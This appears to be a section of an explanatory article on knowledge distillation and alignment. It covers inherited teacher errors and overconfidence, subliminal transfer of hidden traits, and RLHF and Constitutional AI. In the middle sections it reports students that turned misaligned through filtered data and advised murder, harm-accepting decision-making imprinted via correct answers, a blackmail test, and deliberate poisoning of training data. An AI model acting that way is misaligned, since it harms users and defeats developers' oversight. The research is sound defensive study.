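When Li and colleagues extended the reverse-KL training to 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs reached roughly the teacher's error rate. The other five stayed at or below one error in 800 lists. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs also reached roughly the teacher's rate. Two developers could therefore use the same teacher and settings, and only one might end up with the fault.

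The mistake can also spread quickly from a very low starting rate. Among Qwen3 students that ended 0.11% of their lists early before training, that rate rose by 11.7 points in 42 steps, while among those that started at 0.05% it rose by 1.0. For Qwen3.5 4B, the threshold for rapid spread was somewhere between 0.09% and 0.33%. Such low rates are hard to detect before training. A developer who checked 1,000 lists from a student with a 0.11% rate would have a one-in-three chance of seeing no early endings.

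A student can copy a teacher's rare mistake while learning a related common behaviour. Li and colleagues built a student that often wrote too many items in a list but never too few. They used reverse KL to train it to match a teacher that usually stopped at the end of the list but occasionally stopped too early. The student learned to stop at the end, but its rate of stopping too early rose by 9 points. A teacher without this fault corrected the overlong lists just as well and caused almost no early endings. Stopping at the end and stopping too early are obviously related, unlike the hidden traits covered in the next section.

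Some developers exaggerate the teacher's scores in the hope that the student will outperform it, but this can also amplify the teacher's mistakes. With moderate exaggeration, one student's error rate rose by 48.1 percentage points from 1.3%, compared with 19.8 points under ordinary reverse KL, and the student ended up far worse than its teacher.

The delay may not apply to the teacher's natural habits. In a mathematics experiment with a much larger training budget, the student adopted many of the teacher's phrases that had appeared in none of 1,024 earlier student answers. It typically closed 97% of the gap between how often it and the teacher used those phrases. Most of the phrases combined words the student already used, so they may have been easier to learn than the artificial errors.

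Standard tests can miss the inherited mistake because many use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If a student closes the list early 20% of the time, continuing is still more likely, so the student passes. The Qwen3 students produced almost perfect lists under greedy decoding but made the mistake at the teacher's rate in ordinary sampling. Greedy tests revealed some of the damage in Olmo 3 and Llama, but Li and colleagues recommend testing on sampled answers as well.

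For a short training run, reverse KL still looks safer. Whenever a forward-KL student had picked up the fault, Li and colleagues could find a reverse-KL student of about the same quality that made far fewer errors. But the formula applies equally to good behaviour, so reverse KL may also be slow to teach a useful skill that the student almost never shows, though they tested only mistakes.

### Copying confidence without the knowledge

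A student can also learn the style of a good answer without learning the facts behind it. If a teacher gives the exact year a small town was founded and the student has never learned that date, training on the answer makes the student more likely to produce precise dates for towns it has learned nothing about.

The best-known evidence, now mostly of historical interest, is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned student models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But in automatic tests, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers hardly covered. They had picked up ChatGPT's style much more readily than its accuracy.

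Later distillation has made students much more accurate, as with those trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, so this was not a general limit on what a student can learn. It is still a good reason not to judge a student by how convincing its answers sound.

A student can also copy its teacher's confidence without matching its accuracy. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a calibrated teacher states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. A student that copies this confidence but is right only 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 points. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that measured whether distilled agents' confidence matches their success on tasks they carry out themselves.

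The risk is greater when the teacher has seen the answer, as in the self-distillation methods described earlier. Such a teacher has good reason to be almost certain, but the student has to answer without that help. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the teacher's chance of success is then too high a target for the student's confidence, and measures the effect by asking models to state their confidence after each answer. The table shows the results before and after self-distillation from a teacher that had seen a worked example.

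| Model and task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, science | 31.0% → 49.1% | 89.7% → 97.2% | 58.7 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, using tools | 64.7% → 67.6% | 97.1% → 99.6% | 32.4 → 32.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science | 33.8% → 45.2% | 83.1% → 88.2% | 49.3 → 43.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, using tools | 54.4% → 67.6% | 91.1% → 98.1% | 36.7 → 30.5 |

Distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' figures, although they write that it made overconfidence worse. Confidence rose in every row, but accuracy rose more. The gap also narrowed in all four cases with a second distillation method.

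The clearer damage is that a model's confidence can stop distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. On the tool-use task, the chance that Qwen3 gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09, because it had become almost certain about everything. But for Olmo 3 on the same task, that chance rose from 0.35 to 0.50.

Their remedy is to use the teacher to train the student's answers but not its confidence. The student attempts each training question several times, a verifier marks the attempts, and the success rate becomes the target for the student's confidence. If three of eight attempts are right, the target is 37.5%. This reduced Qwen3's overconfidence on the tool-use task from 32 points to slightly below zero, and Olmo 3's on science from 43 points to 8, with little or no loss of accuracy. On science, Qwen3 ended up 12 points underconfident.

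Students may also give less varied answers than their teachers if they are trained on only one answer per question. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, ten small students trained this way on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions varied less than GPT-2 did. But in another test in the same paper, the students varied slightly more than their teacher, so the evidence is weak. Training on five answers per question instead of one raised the students' average similarity to the correct answers from 0.319 to 0.353.

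### Correcting the teacher's mistakes

Developers can reduce the mistakes a student inherits, but each remedy needs some ground truth.

| Remedy | Ground truth it needs | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the teacher's wrong answers | A known answer or a verifier for each training question | Its text |
| Replace the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate | A verifier for each training question | Its probabilities |
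| Have the teacher predict the student's errors | Labelled examples of the same task | Repeated retraining |
| Calibrate the teacher | An exact verifier for related questions | Its probabilities, and a copy to adjust |

Filtering is the simplest remedy. The developer compares each of the teacher's answers with the known correct answer and keeps only the matches. For the unfinished lists in *ErrOPD*, a program that counts the items would be enough. The gains from the trust function in the previous section suggest that filtering also helps on general-knowledge questions.

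The teacher's preferences are not a good substitute for known answers. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had students attempt each question 16 times and compared right and wrong attempts at the same question. On 22% to 66% of questions, depending on the models and the subject, the distillation loss favoured a wrong attempt over a right one. Larger teachers helped little. On one set of difficult knowledge questions, the figure was 60% with an 8B Qwen3 teacher and 66% with a 32B one.

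Filtering also removes more hard questions than easy ones. If a teacher gets 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, a training set that was half hard questions will be only 18% hard questions after filtering. A check on the final answer also lets through lucky guesses and faulty reasoning. On-policy distillation has no teacher-written answers to discard, so the developer has to use the verifier to decide which of the teacher's scores to trust, as in the methods described earlier.

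In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) use the teacher to estimate the student's errors instead of the answers. The student first makes predictions on labelled examples, and the developer calculates the errors, called residuals. The teacher learns to predict these residuals and then estimates them for new, unlabelled inputs. The developer uses the estimates to correct the student and repeats the process.

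Suppose the right answer is 10, and an overly cautious teacher captures only 80% of any pattern it learns. A student that copies the teacher's answer gets 8, however much data it has. A student that starts from zero and corrects itself using the teacher's estimates gets much closer:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's error before the round | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Teacher's estimate of it | 8 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
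| Student's answer after the round | 8 | 9.6 | 9.92 |

This works because the teacher's mistake shrinks along with the error it estimates. If the teacher instead added 2 to every estimate, the student would settle at 12.

Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that in some cases of kernel ridge regression, a type of curve fitting, a student that copies a biased teacher keeps a constant error at any sample size, even with the best possible tuning. If the student is trained with residuals instead, its error falls towards zero as fast as any method could achieve from the same data.

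The tests used small models, including one that sorted photographs into ten kinds. The teacher learned from clean photographs, and the student had to classify distorted ones. Copying the teacher's answers worked slightly better when the distortion was mild, and using residuals worked better when it was severe, especially with a heavily biased teacher. Retraining a teacher in every round would take far more computation with a large language model, and would be impossible if the developer could reach the model only through a company's interface.

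Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, address the case where a developer can check answers to some questions but not to the ones that matter. For example, a company might have an answer key for its English questions but not for its Thai ones. "Calibration" here means adjusting the teacher's probabilities to favour answers that the verifier scores highly. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

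1. The teacher answers a question that the verifier can check. At a random point in the answer, the algorithm takes the teacher's next token and an alternative from the student.
2. A pretrained reference model chooses between the two tokens and completes the answer, and the verifier scores it.
3. If the score is perfect, the algorithm raises the chosen token's probability in an adjustable copy of the teacher. With a lower score, it does so less often.
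4. The student answers questions that the verifier can't check, and trains towards the adjusted teacher.

The paper's main example shows how copying even a good teacher can make a student less accurate. It has eight yes-or-no questions in two groups of four, and the student can learn only one probability of "yes" for each group. "Yes" is correct for three questions in group A and two in group B. The teacher favours the correct answer on seven of the eight. But on one uncertain question in each group it slightly favours "yes", which is right in A and wrong in B, so its average answers for the two groups are nearly equal. A student that copies it says "yes" 58% of the time in A and 57% in B. The best student, which must also stay fairly close to a 50–50 reference model, would say "yes" 62% of the time in A and 50% in B. The copying student's accuracy is 51.9% and the best student's is 53.1%,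 a small difference that more training on the same teacher would never remove.

Hu and colleagues prove that their student approaches the best one, but halving the proven limit on the student's shortfall takes 16 times as many verifier checks and about 256 times as many student answers. The proof also assumes that one adjustment to the teacher is right for both sets of questions. If it is only approximately right, the limit includes an extra error that grows with the length of the answer. Hu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models.

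### Mistakes in the ground truth

All these remedies treat the labels or the verifier as correct. If an answer key is wrong, a filter discards the teacher's right answers and keeps those that repeat the key's mistake. A teacher that predicts residuals would likewise change a student's right answer to a wrong one. Random labelling mistakes tend to average out, but consistent ones, which include some social biases, don't.

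Li and colleagues' teachers acquired their fault through ordinary fine-tuning on altered lists, which shows how faithfully a model can learn a consistent mistake from its labels. The researchers varied how many lists they cut short for each version of the Qwen3 teacher, then used each version to train students for 42 steps.

| Training lists cut short | Teacher's error rate | Student, forward KL | Student, reverse KL |
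|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 2.25% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 7.2% | 8.0% | 4.1% | under 0.05% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 13.4% | under 0.05% |
| 50% | 48.3% | 25.2% | 0% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 62.8% | 0% |

The teachers reproduced the mistake at almost exactly the rate it appeared in their training data, even when it affected only one list in 45. The reverse-KL students avoided it, but they had already learned from complete lists. A developer whose only labels contain the mistake would not have a student trained this way to start from.

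## Can a teacher pass on traits that its answers do not show?

A developer can tell that a teacher ends its lists early by counting the items in its answers. But a teacher can also pass on a trait through answers that contain no mistakes and are unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed this with lists of numbers. Nature published the full study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

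### A preference for owls

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Tell a model in its prompt that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in a fixed format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the prompt about owls. This is the student.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a GPT-4.1 student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, did so 12% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't produce the preference by itself.

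Misalignment passed to students in the same way. Cloud and colleagues generated the number lists with a teacher that gave malicious answers, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student still gave harmful answers. In examples from Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, it proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to kill him.

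In a more realistic test, Cloud and colleagues trained a student on the misaligned teacher's written reasoning for mathematics problems. They kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that the filters may have missed something. But Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the trait in the data, either by asking language models to look for it or by reading many examples themselves. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at picking out the ones linked to a trait.

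Training other models on the same lists gives better evidence. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed the preference for owls to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5. If the lists contained a disguised reference to owls, other capable models should have been able to learn from it too.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues prove that if a student and teacher start with the same weights, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The main idea takes four steps:

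1. Both models start with weights θ. The teacher acquires its trait through a small change *d*, so its weights are θ + *d*.
2. Let the matrix *J* describe how much each weight affects each output on some input. The teacher's outputs on that input then differ from the starting model's by about *Jd*.
3. The student trains to close this difference. With the squared error and a learning rate of η, its first update is η*J*ᵀ*Jd*.
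4. The product of this update and the teacher's change shows whether they point the same way:

$$d \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J d) = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer whenever the trait has changed the teacher's output on that input at all, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Their sum determines how it continues a list of numbers, and the first weight alone determines its preference for owls.

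| Model | First weight (owls) | Second weight | Sum (numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Teacher | 1.10 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| Student with the same start, after training | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| Student with a different start, before training | 0.90 | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| Student with a different start, after training | 0.80 | 1.30 | 2.1 |

Both students learn to match the teacher's sum of 2.1 by changing their two weights equally. The first student picks up half of the teacher's extra preference for owls, though its training included no questions about animals. The second must lower its weights to match the same sum, which reduces its preference for owls.

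The theorem gives the direction of the student's movement but not its size, which may be too small to notice. It also covers only one training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps could move the student in a different direction once the teacher is far from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) gives evidence from a digit classifier that the effect can last through many steps.

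Cloud and colleagues used such a classifier to show that subliminal learning isn't specific to language. Their student learned to recognise digits without seeing any handwritten digits or any of the teacher's digit scores. It trained only on the teacher's other outputs, which had no assigned meaning. This goes further than the earlier experiment with photographs of clothing, in which the student copied the teacher's digit probabilities.

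### Does the student need the same starting weights?

The theorem shows that a shared starting point is sufficient for the effect, but not that it is necessary. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, preferences did not pass reliably between teachers and students made from different base models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably come from the same earlier version. According to the Nature abstract, the base models can be the same or "behaviourally matched".

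*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a teacher can pass on traits that its answers do not show. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. Blank and colleagues measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts these activations on average. This average shift is called a steering vector because adding it to the activations of a model without the prompt makes the model behave as if it had the prompt.

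They then tested whether the vector carries the trait. Removing it from a prompted teacher stopped the teacher's numbers from passing on the preference, and adding it to a model without the prompt caused that model's numbers to pass it on. Training gave the student a similar vector, and undoing the student's shift in that direction removed over half of the acquired behaviour. The explanation also helps predict which preferences transfer. For four of the sixteen animals tested, including frogs and giraffes, the vector had no effect on the model's stated preference, and students didn't learn the preference either.

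Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, so a vector's side effects on one model's numbers should have little influence on another model. Blank and colleagues tested this without training students across models, by checking whether adding a model's own cat vector helped it predict numbers written by a different cat-loving model. It helped reliably only when the same model had written the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that the teacher and student must share a starting point, because the student needs the same internal structure as the teacher to recover the trait from the numbers.

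In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found that a teacher can pass on a trait to a student that did not start from the same weights. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which let them vary the starting weights and the training text separately. They trained many students with different settings and recorded the probability each gave to the teacher's favourite animal. The table shows how many students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median rise among those students, in percentage points.

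| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
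| Pythia with 160M and 410M parameters | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would explain. For the Pythia models that differed in both respects, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas chance would rarely produce more than 586. But the median effect was small, even though it counts only students that beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

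The three studies differ enough that their results don't contradict each other much:

| | Cloud and colleagues | Blank and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Chat models, including GPT-4.1 | Chat models with 7B parameters | Small models without chat training |
| Test between models | Train a student on another model's numbers | See whether a model's own vector helps it predict another model's numbers | Train a student on another model's numbers or probabilities |
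| Measure | How often the student names the animal | Change in prediction loss | Probability of the animal's name |
| Result | No reliable transfer between unrelated models | Reliable help only for the same model's numbers | Transfer in every condition, usually small |

A test that counts answers could easily miss a rise of one or two points in a probability. Transfer is clearly much stronger when the teacher and student share the whole model, but the shared starting weights account for only part of this effect. Among the OLMo models, sharing the training text mattered at least as much.

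Tang and colleagues also found transfer with on-policy distillation, in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is less surprising, because the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including animal names, even when the text mentions no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's top ten tokens, excluding animal names greatly reduced transfer, and almost none remained from the 160M Pythia model to the 410M one. Much of the signal is therefore visible in the teacher's probabilities.

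The studies also disagree about the kind of training required. Blank and colleagues found no preference transfer when they trained all of a student's weights. They saw it only with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model while training all its weights, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary.

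Researchers also don't yet know what in the numbers carries the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random to match how often each number had come first in the teacher's answers. These random lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier tests on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

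A preference can arise even without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on random numbers, leaving out the ones that they calculated would push the model away from a chosen animal. This changed which animals the models named as their favourites. The most effective numbers to leave out varied between models, even between versions trained with the same recipe, so the links between numbers and animals appear to be largely accidental.

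### Correct science answers that change decisions about harm

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested a more serious trait than a liking for owls, and they used ordinary distillation rather than lists of random numbers. They trained two versions of the same 32B Qwen3 model on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid it. They then tested the models on ManagerBench, where a model running an operation must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting version avoided harm in 24.9% of cases, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3% and the original model in 50.6%. Their scores on general knowledge questions were almost the same.

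All the teachers then answered science and other technical questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each teacher. The students therefore trained on the same questions, and their training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The table shows how often two of the students avoided harm after training.

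| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The teachers were 31 points apart, and their students ended up 28 and 23 points apart. Granite is an IBM model, so the trait passed between model families. A third student, Ministral 8B, shifted in the same directions.

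The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a 24B Mistral model as the teacher. Ministral again shifted in the expected directions, but by less. The Qwen student's results were only partly in the expected order, and the three Granite students hardly differed. Tang and Yen did not establish the cause. A smaller difference between the teachers probably isn't the main reason, because the two Mistral teachers avoided harm in 21.2% and 48.0% of cases, a gap nearly as wide as the one between the Qwen3 teachers.

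The trait was also fairly specific. In two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests, the teacher's version had no consistent effect on the students.

These results may have a different cause from those of the owl experiment. Written explanations can convey an attitude through emphasis and word choice more easily than numbers can, and other models can also learn it. Tang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text.

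To find where the signal was, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, an idea from earlier work on subliminal learning. They gave both teachers the same beginning of an answer and compared their most likely next tokens. A token in the answer is divergent if it was the most likely next token for the teacher that wrote the answer but not for the other teacher. Only about 2% of tokens were divergent, and these were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather".

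Tang and Yen then trained new students that did not learn from those tokens. For comparison, they trained others that did not learn from the same number of random tokens. The table shows the gap in harm avoidance, in percentage points, between students of the two teachers.

| Student | Nothing excluded | Random tokens excluded | Divergence tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
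| Granite 4.1 8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

A small share of the tokens clearly carried much of the trait, and leaving them out did not significantly change accuracy on new technical questions. But much of the gap remained, especially for Qwen. To find these tokens, a developer would also need a second version of the teacher without the trait.

Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference either. On-policy distillation with reverse KL, which delayed the copying of list errors, reduced the difference to 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite. The questions and the training also differed, so this wasn't a matched comparison.

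Later safety training on pairs of better and worse answers raised harm avoidance in students of the harm-accepting teacher from 31.0% to 39.3% for Qwen and from 28.1% to 65.5% for Granite. Students of the original teacher still scored higher after the same training, at 52.1% for Qwen and 72.5% for Granite. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples reduced harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students.

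### Why checking the answers is not enough

Checking a teacher's answers against ground truth removes wrong answers, but every answer in the imprinting experiment was right, as were the mathematics solutions that passed on misalignment. A developer therefore has to assess the teacher separately from its answers, including how it behaves outside the task it is teaching. The abstract of the Nature paper suggests that safety evaluations may also need to examine where models and training data came from.

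Filtering out training answers that show the unwanted behaviour may also fail. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. It examines three traits in a version of Gemini, including a tendency to confuse dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, and considers seven possible reasons why the filters fail.

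The teacher's owner may not know about the trait. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for Nature, told Live Science that someone could deliberately publish useful training data that passes on a malicious goal. He said accidents are the more likely problem at the largest AI companies.

Using a teacher with a different base model than the student's should reduce the risk, but the Granite results show that some risk remains. For tasks that have a verifier, training against it without a teacher avoids this source of traits.

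### Looking for a trait that nobody has named

Most proposed defences require knowing which trait to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to find unknown traits by comparing what a student learns from several tasks. The same teacher writes a dataset for each task, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the base model. Skills such as coding should change the weights much more on some tasks than on others, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change them in nearly the same way each time.

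For example, suppose four datasets change the weights by these amounts in the direction of a trait and of a skill:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 0.375 |

The average change consists mostly of the skill, but dividing by the variance makes the trait stand out. With many weights, the method does this in all directions at once:

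$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average weight change and *S* is a matrix of how the changes vary and covary across datasets. The developer then exaggerates the direction $\hat{u}$ in the student and reads its answers. In Egan and colleagues' tests, the exaggerated students began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing the right amount of the same direction suppressed the preference without reducing performance on the tasks.

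These tests covered only animal preferences in one 7B model. The teacher and student shared a base model, and the teacher had the same prompt for every task. The method could miss a trait that appears only in certain situations, such as a backdoor triggered by a particular input. It also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The developer needs enough access to the teacher to collect several different datasets.

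Testing the student's behaviour directly is simpler, but can give false reassurance. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of models in which each generation learned from the previous one's filtered numbers. When asked about choosing an animal, the first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never mentioned them. These rates come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because more of their teachers' answers passed the filter.

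When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls entirely. But their activations were still shifted in the owl-loving teachers' direction on every question. A developer who tested only without the system prompt would have concluded that the preference was gone, but it would have returned once the prompt was restored. Vo and colleagues detected the preference in the activations using a measure they had built from teachers already trained to prefer owls.

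## How are human labels and teacher models used to align language models?

Aligning a language model means training it to behave as people want. This has no ground truth of the kind arithmetic has, where anyone can check that the coat in the earlier example cost £100. No calculation can settle how a chatbot should reply to someone who wants help writing an angry letter to a landlord, so developers use human judgements instead. They have people write good answers or choose the best of several.

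Human labellers' judgements are less reliable than an answer key. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, its labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Labellers also get tired, and they tend to prefer answers that flatter them or share their opinions, which teaches a model to flatter users and agree with them. Developers now often have a teacher model do some of the judging by following written principles.

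### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3:

1. Labellers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers written by models. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
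3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

Ranking nine answers provides 36 comparisons. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) places such comparisons between model-written labels and exact ground truth, because they are cheaper than exact labels but more informative than a model's guesses. For each comparison, the reward model's loss is

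$$L = -\log\frac{1}{1+\exp(r_{\text{worse}}-r_{\text{better}})}$$

where *r* is the score of each answer. If 73% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is lowest when A scores higher by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The reward model therefore learns how popular an answer is with the labellers, which may differ from how good it is.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%.

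OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who supplied the preferences. To see whether other people would agree with them, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The reward models had learned more than individual quirks, but all the labellers worked for the same project, and over 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the language model to a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

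Labels also depend on the labellers' instructions. During training, labellers put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm, but in the final tests OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person could therefore correctly choose different answers in the two stages.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model strongly favour answers that are only slightly preferred. InstructGPT's training maximises the score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model. At the optimum, a difference of *d* between the scores of two answers multiplies their relative odds by exp(*d*/β).

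Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a certain word, and labellers prefer otherwise identical answers with that word 52% of the time. The difference in score is log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. With β at 0.05, the odds of an answer containing the word rise about fivefold, so 36% of answers would contain it after training. Real training usually stops before the optimum, so the rise would probably be smaller. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar explanation for chatbots' overuse of certain words, in which training entrenches evaluators' preferences that are too slight for anyone to notice.

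### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant trained on their labels often refused to answer controversial questions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmfulness with a model's judgements, based on a written "constitution" of about ten principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness.

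The first stage starts with a model already trained with human feedback to be helpful. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, for example, the model first recommended an app. It then criticised that answer for invading the neighbour's privacy, and its new answer advised against the hacking. The model revises each answer several times, using randomly chosen principles, and the developer then fine-tunes a pretrained model on the final versions.

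In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle. Bai and colleagues combined these choices with human choices about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), while the version that uses only human choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

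Crowd workers found the new assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels, at the same level of helpfulness. But Bai and colleagues had told these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the earlier labels had rewarded evasive answers. The result may therefore be due as much to the new instructions as to replacing human labellers with a model.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the AI's feedback still depends on a constitution that humans wrote. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger group of people should develop future versions.

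### A direct comparison of human and AI labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a better-controlled test at Google. They had a large PaLM 2 model choose between pairs of answers that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI's, then used each to train a small PaLM 2 model. Human raters compared the resulting models' answers with those of a baseline, the small model before reinforcement learning. The figures in brackets are adjusted for answer length.

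| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline's | 73% (61%) | 71% (59%) |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline's | 64% (61%) | 63% (61%) |
| Harmless dialogue: rated harmless | 76% (78%) | 88% (91%) |
| Estimated cost of one label | $0.67 | $0.06 |

Raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels for 50% of summaries and 52% of helpful dialogues, so the two methods worked about equally well on those tasks. AI labels worked better for harmlessness, where the baseline gave harmless answers 64% of the time. Much of the apparent improvement in summaries over the baseline came from length, since both trained models wrote longer ones.

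Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels only on summaries where the human labeller had been confident, and the labels matched on 78% of them. Agreement across all summaries would probably be somewhat lower. An earlier study found that people agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of summaries, so the 78% figure probably makes the AI look more reliable relative to a person than it is.

Lee and colleagues describe the method as independent of human annotation, but they selected the best labelling prompt for each task by comparing the AI's choices with 3,000 to 4,000 human ones. A developer without human labels could not have identified the best prompt.

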